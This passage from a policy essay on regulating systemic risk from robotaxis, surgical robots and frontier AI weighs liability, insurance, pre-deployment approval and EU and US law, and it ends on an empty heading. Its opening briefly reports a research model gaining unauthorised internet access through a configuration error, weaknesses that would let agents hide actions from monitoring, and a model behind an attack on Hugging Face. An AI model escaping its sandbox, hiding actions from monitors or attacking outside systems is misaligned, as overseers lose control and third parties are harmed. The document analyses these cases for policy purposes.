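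OpenAI's decision to shelve the earlier version is good evidence that a company will sometimes delay a product over safety. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided when a model had passed, and outsiders can't easily check whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its authorised tasks better than the earlier version did. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hurry, since Anthropic, its main rival, was days away from listing its shares.

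Holding back a release does not prevent harm during training and testing. That September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood disclosed several more weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A rule requiring approval only before a model went on sale would not have covered the research model in September or the one behind most of the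 attack on Hugging Face.

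## Liability, insurance and limits before deployment

If withdrawal comes too late for a systemic failure, that is a reason to require a regulator's approval before anyone uses an autonomous system, but not a sufficient one. Liability might make approval unnecessary, since the prospect of paying for a disaster can make a company careful long before one happens. Approval also requires a regulator who can recognise the danger in advance, and it has to prevent more harm than it causes, which is uncertain if it keeps safe cars off the road.

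### Liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares the two approaches on four factors: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it caused, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to administer. He concludes that liability is appropriate for ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation.

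The table applies his factors to a robotaxi that hits a pedestrian and to a fleet that blocks a city and delays its ambulances.

| Factor | One car hits a pedestrian | A fleet blocks a city |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows its software best: favours liability | The company knows its software, the city knows its roads and hospitals: mixed |
| Ability to pay | Almost certain: favours liability | Doubtful for a small company: favours regulation |
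| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Low, because the victim knows which car it was: favours liability | High, because the harm is spread out and hard to trace: favours regulation |
| Administrative cost | One lawsuit, and only if there is a crash: favours liability | Many small claims afterwards, or inspections every year: mixed |

Liability can deal with a single crash fairly easily. When a stopped fleet blocks a city, the factors lean towards regulation, though not all of them do. One factor is whether the operator could pay for the harm, which depends on who runs the fleet. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, could probably pay for most conceivable stoppages.

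The bigger problem is that companies can escape lawsuits. A patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late would have to prove that the delay, rather than the illness, caused the harm, and might have to work out which of several companies' cars blocked the ambulance. Courts can partly compensate by raising the damages in cases that succeed. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that if a company pays for only a fraction q of the harm it causes, damages of 1/q times the harm restore the right incentive. If one case in four succeeds, the company should pay four times the harm in that case. Higher damages don't help if the company can't pay even the ordinary amount.

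It is less clear whether liability or regulation has lower administrative costs. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the time of the people involved cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to inspect fleets every year, including the many years when nothing goes wrong.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor safety regulation is always better, and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and companies that might avoid paying for harm have too little to fear from lawsuits.

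### A company that cannot pay for a disaster

Lawyers call someone who can't pay a court's award in full "judgment proof". A person with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that costs $100,000 than one that costs $30,000, as Shavell points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let x be what a company spends on safety, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L the harm. Society would like the company to minimise

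x + p(x)L

but a company whose assets y are smaller than L minimises roughly

x + p(x)y

and therefore stops spending on safety too soon.

Suppose a robotaxi company has assets of $200 million, and its whole fleet has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing in a way that does $5 billion of harm. A backup system that halved that chance would cost $10 million a year and save society an average of $25 million a year, so it would be worth buying. But the company can lose no more than $200 million, so the backup would save it only $1 million a year on average, and it doesn't buy one. The company would need assets of $2 billion before the backup paid for itself.

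That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If courts would require the backup, a company that installs it avoids liability altogether, so the backup is worth buying for any company with more than $1 billion in assets. The same result holds more generally in Shavell's model, where negligence gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful than strict liability does, though the poorest still take too little care.

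However, under a negligence rule, courts mostly judge how carefully a company acts, not how many cars it runs. A company that takes the required care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so liability gives it no reason to run fewer cars. If harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars, fleet size is one of the main things a rule should restrain.

A tax on expected harm would avoid both problems, because the company would pay a modest sum every year instead of one it couldn't afford after the disaster. In the example, the tax would be $50 million a year without the backup and $25 million with it, so the company would install the backup. But the government would have to know that the chance of disaster was 1 per cent a year, and hardly anyone has good data on an event that happens once a century.

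One way to strengthen liability is to make a richer party pay as well, such as a parent company that controls the operator. Another is to require a minimum level of assets, but this shuts out small companies, including careful ones. Marchant and Bazzi fear that heavier liability for crashes could also keep safe cars off the road.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer could turn the risk of a rare disaster into an annual premium. The robotaxi company in the example would buy such a policy only if the law required it. A fair premium for $5 billion of cover would be $50 million a year, and $48 million of that would pay for harm that the company could never have paid for itself.

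Whether the requirement makes the fleet safer depends on whether the insurer can check that the backup is working. With that check, the insurer can cut the premium by $25 million, and the company will spend $10 million to get the discount. Without it, the premium stays the same, and the company has less reason to be careful than before because its own $200 million is no longer at stake. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same conclusion about insurance requirements in general.

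Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this reasoning to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, leave them to bear part of each loss, inspect them, refuse to cover them, and pay for safety research. Trout weighs these tools against moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. He expects insurance to add little safety when a product harms its own customers, because buyers and courts already put pressure on the maker, but to add more for catastrophes that harm outsiders.

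Trout doesn't think that a general duty to insure would achieve this. He proposes a narrow one with several conditions:

- It covers catastrophes, which ordinary policies typically exclude, and leaves out routine claims.
- A single specialised insurer covers a few major developers. Ideally it is a mutual, which its customers own.
- Developers can't use a pure captive, an insurer that belongs to the company it covers, because the risk would stay where it was.

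Trout argues that insurance works best if the law makes one party pay regardless of fault. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could profit from a market for such insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical. The cases Trout cites from their work include insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, and insurers that encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

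Insurers also have difficulty pricing the risk of a fleet blocking a city's streets, because they have reasonable data on robotaxi crashes but no such record for blockages. For crashes, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers.

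Insurance works best when losses rarely coincide. A mutual insurer that covers five AI developers spreads the risk poorly if their models share a weakness, because all five may claim at the same time. If the claims exceed the insurer's funds, the government will probably have to pay the rest, and companies that expect a bailout have less reason to be careful.

### Licensed private regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets, in which a government sets safety targets and licenses private companies to check that AI companies meet them. Every AI company has to hire one of these regulators, which compete for its business. The regulators may have the power to demand audits, impose fines or revoke licences. Competition is supposed to produce better ways of finding unsafe systems than a government office would invent.

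How the government pays these regulators matters a great deal. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two payment schemes. In the model, AI companies see how thorough the regulators are before deciding how safely to behave.

One scheme pays a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. Suppose thorough checks cost $1 million per company and the bounty is $2 million. If the checks are good enough to make every company operate safely, the regulator catches nobody and loses $1 million on each company it checks. It then has a reason to cut back on checks, and the companies have a reason to take risks again once they notice.

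Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. If the payment is $2 million per company, a thorough regulator makes $1 million after the cost of its checks. A lazy regulator saves that cost but risks losing the whole payment. With these figures, a regulator earns more by being thorough if the government discovers more than half of the failures that a lazy regulator misses. The scheme therefore still needs a government that can judge AI systems reasonably well on its own.

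In the model, regulatory markets balance risk against needless restriction better than direct government regulation does, but they still slow companies down unnecessarily when the real danger is low. This is a theoretical result, and a real market could have problems that the model leaves out. AI companies choose their own regulator, so they may prefer a lenient one. If they all choose the same one, any danger that its tests overlook will go unnoticed everywhere.

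### Approval before deployment

Requiring approval before deployment is the most direct remedy, because it can keep a dangerous system out of use before anyone depends on it. How well this works depends on what the regulator tests. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX despite its flawed software, and testing robotaxis one at a time would not show how 800 of them would behave in a power cut.

Regulators who require approval before deployment also have to decide how to treat updates. If every new version needs approval and the regulator takes a month, repairs are delayed by a month. If updates are exempt, a company can change the approved product the next day, and an update like CrowdStrike's would escape review.

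Companies often know more about their systems than regulators do, which is a serious problem for any rule that tells them what to build. For advanced AI models, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting mainly with principles, which state an aim, such as that a system should be safe and secure. Rules prescribe a step, such as a particular test. They are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how companies apply the principles, and regulators would build up their expertise quickly. More of the requirements would become rules as knowledge improved.

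For robotaxis, a principle might be that a fleet must not obstruct ambulances during a power cut. A rule might give each car 60 seconds to leave the traffic lane after a signal goes dark. The principle lets the company find the best method, but also leaves it room to claim that almost anything complies.

Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety measures and that regulators are better at judging those measures than designing them. They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, so they want close oversight. They accept that if these assumptions are wrong, regulators may need more detailed rules from the start. The assumption about knowledge is only half true for city streets, because the company understands its software but the fire department knows which streets its engines use and how long a tow truck takes to arrive.

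### Preparing for rare disasters

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that regulators should prepare for large harms from AI even though nobody can predict them well. Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an unexpected event with extreme consequences that seems easy to explain afterwards. Kolt doubts that companies will prevent such events on their own, because they are racing their competitors and are unlikely to bear the cost of harm that spreads across a society.

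He proposes five principles for regulators: try to anticipate large-scale harm, use several strategies with different weaknesses, choose strategies they can scale up, keep testing new ones, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. The advice to diversify applies the logic of common-cause failures to regulation. If insurance, approval and incident reports all depend on the same safety test, one flaw in that test undermines all three.

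Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes can change a decision. If the backup system in the earlier example cost $30 million a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, because it prevents only $25 million of harm a year on average. If the regulator counts catastrophic harm double, the benefit becomes $50 million and the backup passes. The argument for the extra weight is that people tend to neglect rare disasters and that a devastated city may not recover as insurers assume. But the weight is hard to choose, since a large enough one would justify almost any restriction.

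### Keeping a failure local

Regulators can also accept that some systems will fail and try to limit how far those failures spread. Five measures could help, each with a different drawback.

Releasing an update in stages reduces the risk of common-cause failures from the update, but it also delays good repairs. For example, a repair might prevent one injury a day across a fleet. If the operator installs it on a tenth of the cars and waits ten days before updating the rest, the delay leads to about nine injuries. But the repair might contain a new fault that would injure 100 people before anyone stopped it, or only ten if it were confined to the trial. Waiting is then better only if the chance of such a fault is above 10 per cent. Most updates fix nothing so urgent, so delaying them for a trial does very little harm.

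A cap on fleet size limits the damage from a common cause and can also prevent a cascade. In the earlier example of a blackout, remote staff could keep up with only 400 of the company's 800 cars, so the cap would be 400. A company that wanted to run all 800 could double its staff or program its cars to need help half as often. Because the cap rises when the company fixes the problem, it gives the company a reason to do so, unlike a fixed number of permits. Passengers face higher fares or longer waits under the cap.

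A cap on each company's fleet doesn't help if every company relies on the same mobile network. A cap on the total number of vehicles does help, but someone has to divide up the permits, and existing companies will probably get most of them. A total cap also slows harms that accumulate, such as congestion. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), from a news site that favours public transport, cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. A charge per mile would discourage empty driving more directly than a cap.

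A fallback system prevents a common-cause failure only if it doesn't share the fault. Separately written programs often contain the same mistakes, so a fallback is safer if it does something simpler or relies on people. Hospitals, for instance, could have surgeons do by hand one in ten of the operations they would normally do with a robot, so that they keep the skills to take over if the robots fail.

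Keeping surgeons in practice can harm patients. With 10,000 operations a month, surgeons would do 1,000 by hand. If hand surgery harms one more patient in 500 than the robot does, the practice harms two extra patients a month. Suppose it also lets surgeons treat 90 per cent of patients during a month without the robots, so that about 23 patients are harmed that month instead of 50. The practice is then worthwhile only if the robots are unavailable for a month more often than about once every 13 or 14 months, which would make them very unreliable. If hand surgery harms only one more patient in 5,000, one such month in 18 years is enough to justify the practice. Hospitals would therefore need to know how well their surgeons still operate by hand before adopting such a rule.

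Using surgical robots from two suppliers across hospitals protects against a fault in either supplier's product, much as Beale and colleagues advise banks to diversify differently from one another. But some hospitals would have to use the second-best robot, and surgeons who move between hospitals would have to learn both. The protection may also be weaker if both suppliers buy the same camera or train their software on the same data. Before relying on two suppliers, a regulator could test both robots on the same difficult cases and count how often they fail together.

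Emergency drills mainly help stop one failure from causing others. A drill in which 50 cars stopped at once on a Sunday morning might well have exposed the long waits on Waymo's hotline before the San Francisco blackout did. It would have taken some staff time and blocked a few streets. But a drill prepares people only for events that its organisers think of, and practice for a power cut may not help much in a flood.

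### What a delay would cost

If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, every month their deployment is delayed allows injuries they could have prevented. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer is now strong. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at junctions 96 per cent less often than human drivers did (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). Crashes that caused a suspected serious injury were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common.

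The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has since independently reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports one by one to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Companies report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, so comparing the raw numbers would be unfair to the robotaxis. After this adjustment, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

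IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction in crashes of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, and an increase of 4 per cent in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on few crashes. Across all four cities studied, crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent.

These studies have important limits:

- They give crash rates only for Waymo. Other companies don't publish their mileage, and no federal rule makes them.
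- American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles are too few to show a difference in deaths.
- They count only collisions, so they leave out blocked fire engines, as Streetsblog points out, and days on which a whole fleet stops.

Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the federal regulator. That method can't show whether their cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. Regulators lack some information because they haven't required companies to report it. A rule that made every company report its mileage would cost little.

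Waymo's own figures up to June 2026 allow a rough estimate of the harm from delaying deployment. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. If a rule kept 1,000 such cars off the road for a year, and each would have driven 100 miles a day, there would be about 113 more injury crashes, about seven of which would cause a serious injury or a death. Both numbers would be lower if some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home.

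But if the fleet has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, a year's delay removes that risk for the year. If the review also halves the risk for the following ten years, the delay prevents about 0.06 disasters on average. The delay would then be worthwhile only if the disaster were at least as bad as about 120 serious crashes. The San Francisco blackout did far less harm than that, but a fleet that stalled after a major earthquake might do that much.

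A long, general delay in deploying cars as safe as Waymo's is hard to justify on present evidence. Staffing requirements, mileage reports and drills are much easier to justify because they keep few cars off the road. The conclusion could differ for a company with a worse safety record, or for a system whose release nobody can undo, such as an AI model with published weights.

### Rules that make systems more alike

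A regulator can create a common-cause failure by requiring everyone to use the same method. If three robotaxi companies handle floods in different ways, and each company's method fails independently in one flood out of ten, all three fleets fail together in one flood out of 1,000. If the regulator then requires them all to use a better method that fails in only one flood out of 20, each fleet fails half as often. But all three now fail in the same floods, so they fail together 50 times as often as before.

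Regulators can reduce this danger by requiring a result and letting companies choose the method, as Schuett and colleagues' principles would. That may not be enough if every company prepares for the same approval test, because their systems could still have the same blind spots. A regulator could change the test regularly and keep some cases secret, but companies would complain, with some reason, that they couldn't tell in advance what they had to pass.

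Some uniformity across companies is useful. A firefighter who finds a stalled robotaxi in the road needs to be able to move it the same way whichever company owns it. A standard control for this would help stop cascading failures, but if it worked over the internet, a hacker could use it to stop every company's cars at once. A physical switch inside each car would be safer, though firefighters would have to reach the cars one by one.

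## How current law treats single products and systemic risk

A regulator can require a switch for firefighters, a drill or a cap on fleet size only if a law gives it the power. Most safety laws let officials act on one product at a time. Once they show that a product is defective or breaks a rule, they can have it corrected or removed. The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties aimed at systemic risk, but only on companies that make general-purpose AI models.

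### Product rules in the EU AI Act

The Act's product rules cover "high-risk" AI systems. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that this label depends mainly on how people will use the system. For example, a program that evaluates job applicants is high-risk whatever model it runs on.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information* requires a company that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This duty suits a local failure, but it relies on the company to act on what it knows, and Cruise kept its cars running for three weeks after it learned that one had dragged a pedestrian.

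The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. National Law Review reports that this amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

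Robotaxis fall largely outside these rules. Motor vehicle laws are in Section B of the Act's first annex, and the amendment describes AI systems under that section as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act. Future vehicle rules are supposed to incorporate similar requirements "in due course". Medical devices are in Section A, so the Act should apply directly to an autonomous surgical robot from August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved machinery, including many factory robots, from Section A to Section B.

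The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software performs a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, so software meant solely to improve efficiency does not qualify. If a program scheduled maintenance for every surgical robot in a country, its maker could argue that it only improves efficiency, even though a fault could take all the robots out of use in the same week.

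Makers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents. Under the Act, disruption of critical infrastructure, a systemic harm, counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. Streets blocked by cars would rarely meet that test, because the blockage is temporary. If a late ambulance causes a patient lasting harm, that might count under another part of the definition, which covers serious harm to a person's health.

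### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk from general-purpose models by three tests. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

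The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page with the current legal text, states that a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers often estimate this figure by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. With 15 trillion tokens, a model with 400 billion weights would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, while one with 70 billion weights would need about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

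The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. One criterion is how many businesses use the model. Kierans and colleagues note that the law presumes an impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. They find it unclear which other circumstances would lead the Commission to act.

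A company whose model has systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must also notify the Commission while developing the model, and an open-source licence doesn't exempt it from these extra duties. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

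*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company promises to reduce systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled is strong when the company hosts the model but weak once the weights have been published.

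The AI Office also supervises many finished products built on general-purpose models, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the model behind it. It has no authority over AI in medical devices and other products with their own safety laws. It can inspect a company's premises, demand access to a system and fine a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it obstructs an investigation. If a national regulator reports a suspected violation, the AI Office has up to four months under the European Union regulation to say whether it will act. The office can act sooner or on its own initiative, but four months would be far too long for a fault that spreads as quickly as CrowdStrike's update.

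### What the definition leaves out

Hacker and colleagues object most strongly to the word "specific". They consider three readings. If a type of risk must exist only in the most advanced models, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or spread disinformation. Almost everything qualifies if the risk only has to come from abilities the most advanced models have, such as writing text. They reluctantly conclude that the law falls in between and requires the risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

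False statements are hard to classify as a risk specific to the most advanced models, because they become less frequent as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite research that found a rate of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for the more advanced GPT-4. But total harm also depends on how many people use a model. If one million people each ask the older model a question and ten million ask the newer one, those rates give 400,000 and 2.9 million false answers respectively. Hacker and colleagues see a narrow argument for counting false statements as a systemic risk under the Act, because advanced models may also make their errors more convincing.

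Their broader criticism is that the Act places systemic risk inside one powerful model, whereas finance researchers look for it in how institutions interact. Two ordinary trading programs could start a crash together even if neither is dangerous alone. If thousands of hospitals relied on the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier calculation for notes and had no other way of keeping records, a fault in it would be more disruptive than one in a larger model that only a few laboratories use.

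The European Commission has explained systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", so it could classify the hospitals' model as posing systemic risk because of its reach. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the classification criteria remain tied to a definition built around the most advanced models. Classifying one model also wouldn't address the interaction between two trading programs.

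The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a similar focus. It is voluntary guidance, published in July 2025, that companies can follow to show compliance. It specifies four systemic risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An update that makes a model list the wrong allergies in medical notes doesn't fall under any of them. Companies must also consider other risks to health and safety, which could include such an update, but they have more freedom to decide that it doesn't matter.

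Hacker and colleagues think that an earlier EU law, the Digital Services Act, handles systemic risk better. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Instead of defining systemic risk, it lists four areas that these companies must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
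- harm to public health and minors, and gender-based violence.

A platform comes under these rules because many people use it, however simple its technology, and there is no separate test of market impact. Its duties don't lapse when a competitor builds something more advanced. Hacker and colleagues worry that a model could lose its classification under the AI Act when more advanced models appear, even if it remained as widely used and as risky as before.

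The comparison supports measuring reach, but the Digital Services Act wouldn't itself solve the problem for machines, because a robotaxi fleet or a surgical robot isn't an online platform. Hacker and colleagues also cite other scholars who complain that the open-ended list leaves too much to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms.

The two laws overlap when a platform builds an AI model into its service, as X did with Grok. The 2026 amendment makes the platform's own risk assessment the starting point for examining the AI, but the AI Office can still investigate later. This could help regulators see how a platform spreads a model's mistakes, provided the assessment covers the model and the platform together.

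### Why a simple threshold may still be useful

A rule based on the number of operations used to train a model has practical advantages. A company can estimate the number before training starts and prepare for the duties that will apply, and a regulator doesn't have to prove that society depends on the model. Small companies mostly stay below the threshold. Hacker and colleagues accept these reasons, and propose that the law define systemic risk broadly and state separately which models have extra duties. A model below the threshold would then be exempt for practical reasons, without the law implying that it is safe.

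The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes the threshold as an initial figure that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with tests of what models can do. Otherwise, a developer that learns to train an equally capable model with a third of the operations could go from 2 × 10^25 operations to below the threshold without making the model any safer.

Timing is a better argument than ease of use for counting operations instead of users, since 45 million users is also a simple threshold. A company can count a model's users only after release, but Kierans and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities can appear during training. The OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, so a threshold based on users would not have covered it.

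However, the AI Act might have missed that model too, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release this one. A law with both the training and reach thresholds would cover more cases, but it would still need rules for powerful models that companies don't release.

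### Recalls, permits and approval for vehicles

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if a car violates a standard or has a safety defect. The law defines motor vehicle safety mainly as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in an accident. This definition clearly covers the risk that a car will drag a pedestrian, but less clearly the risk that it will stop in front of an ambulance. NHTSA could argue that someone might run into the stopped car.

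A manufacturer that decides its cars have a safety defect must report it within five working days. If the manufacturer denies that there is a defect, NHTSA has to investigate, reach an initial decision, hear the company's response and issue an order, which the company can challenge in court. The agency has no general power to take cars off the road during this process. Its standing order on automated vehicles requires companies to report crashes, but not mass stoppages without a collision.

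California can act faster because its power comes from permits. A company needs one from the DMV to operate without a driver and another from the utilities commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if the cars pose an unreasonable risk to the public. Rules it proposed in 2025 would also let it limit a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather in which it drives. Its freeway ban on Waymo was a partial restriction of this kind.

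California's AB 1777, which took effect in July 2026, deals more directly with the effects of a whole fleet. Robotaxi companies must staff a telephone line for emergency services. When officials send an electronic message closing an area, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The closure rule would have helped with cars still heading towards the burning substation in San Francisco, but it might have done little for cars that were already stuck, unable to decide whether to cross a junction.

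Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be authorised before use. The government must publish safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. Because the second aim concerns the whole road system, it could cover extra deaths if robotaxis drew passengers off trains, a risk Koopman and Widen warned about. It might still not cover an ambulance delay that causes no road accident.

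Before allowing a robotaxi service under the British law, the government must consult the emergency services and road authorities that the service is likely to affect. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. San Francisco has no such veto. Under the British law, companies and their managers can commit a crime by hiding safety information, and special inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government can suspend an authorisation, with a faster procedure for urgent cases. Most of this is untested because the government doesn't plan to bring the full system into force until the second half of 2027.

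### Clearance and recall of medical devices

Many surgical robots reach the American market through clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The riskiest devices need full approval, with direct evidence that they are safe and effective. Neither process is designed to assess what would happen to a country's patients if every hospital bought the same robot and then had to stop using it.

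The FDA has partly solved the problem of reviewing software updates by letting manufacturers submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Repairs can then reach hospitals quickly, but a fault that the agreed tests miss can reach every hospital just as quickly.

Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily. If a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. After giving the manufacturer a chance for a hearing, the agency can order a recall. However, it cannot legally recall a device from hospitals if removing it would endanger health more than leaving it there.

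This exception matters when patients depend on a robot. In the earlier example, a month's use of a faulty robot would seriously injure about ten patients, while a month without it would harm about 50, so the FDA could not order hospitals to stop using it. The rule leads to a sensible decision at that moment, but it doesn't prevent hospitals from becoming so dependent on a robot that they can't safely stop using it.

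### American state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have considered rules for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). The rules define a disaster by its number of victims or its cost, so they are easier to apply than the EU's definition.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

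New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, then amended the law to bring it close to California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. In Illinois, a 2026 bill called SB 3444 would shield developers that publish safety reports from liability for harm above 100 victims or $1 billion in damage, unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly.

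These definitions fit a sudden catastrophe better than a shared fault that causes harm gradually. Suppose a model puts wrong allergies in medical notes, and one patient dies in each of 60 hospitals over a year. The total exceeds California's threshold of 50, but a court might well treat the deaths as 60 incidents instead of one. Even if it treated them as one, the incident would involve none of the conduct on California's list. SB 53 also gives California no power to order a model off the market. It mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

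### Compensation under the EU's new product liability rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new directive on product liability into national law. It applies to products that go on sale after that date and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Manufacturers must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. They can also be liable for a defect they introduce through an update, or for failing to supply an update the product needs to stay safe.

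The directive makes technical cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving the case, the victim can instead show that the product was likely defective or likely caused the harm. The court can then presume that it did or was, and the company can try to prove otherwise. Courts also consider recalls when deciding whether a product was defective, so a regulator's action can help a victim's lawsuit.

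The directive covers only individual people, and only for death, injury, and some damage to property and data. If a stopped fleet causes 10,000 people to lose €50 each in wages, they lose €500,000 in total, but none of them can recover their lost wages under the directive. The city can't recover the cost of clearing its streets under it either. Other national laws might allow some of these claims. The EU had also proposed a directive specifically on AI liability, but Kierans and colleagues report that it abandoned the plan in early 2025.

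American negligence law can sometimes deal with a weakness that a whole industry shares. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still held it careless, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could find a robotaxi company negligent for installing an update on its whole fleet at once, even if all its competitors did the same.

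### One stopped fleet under three laws

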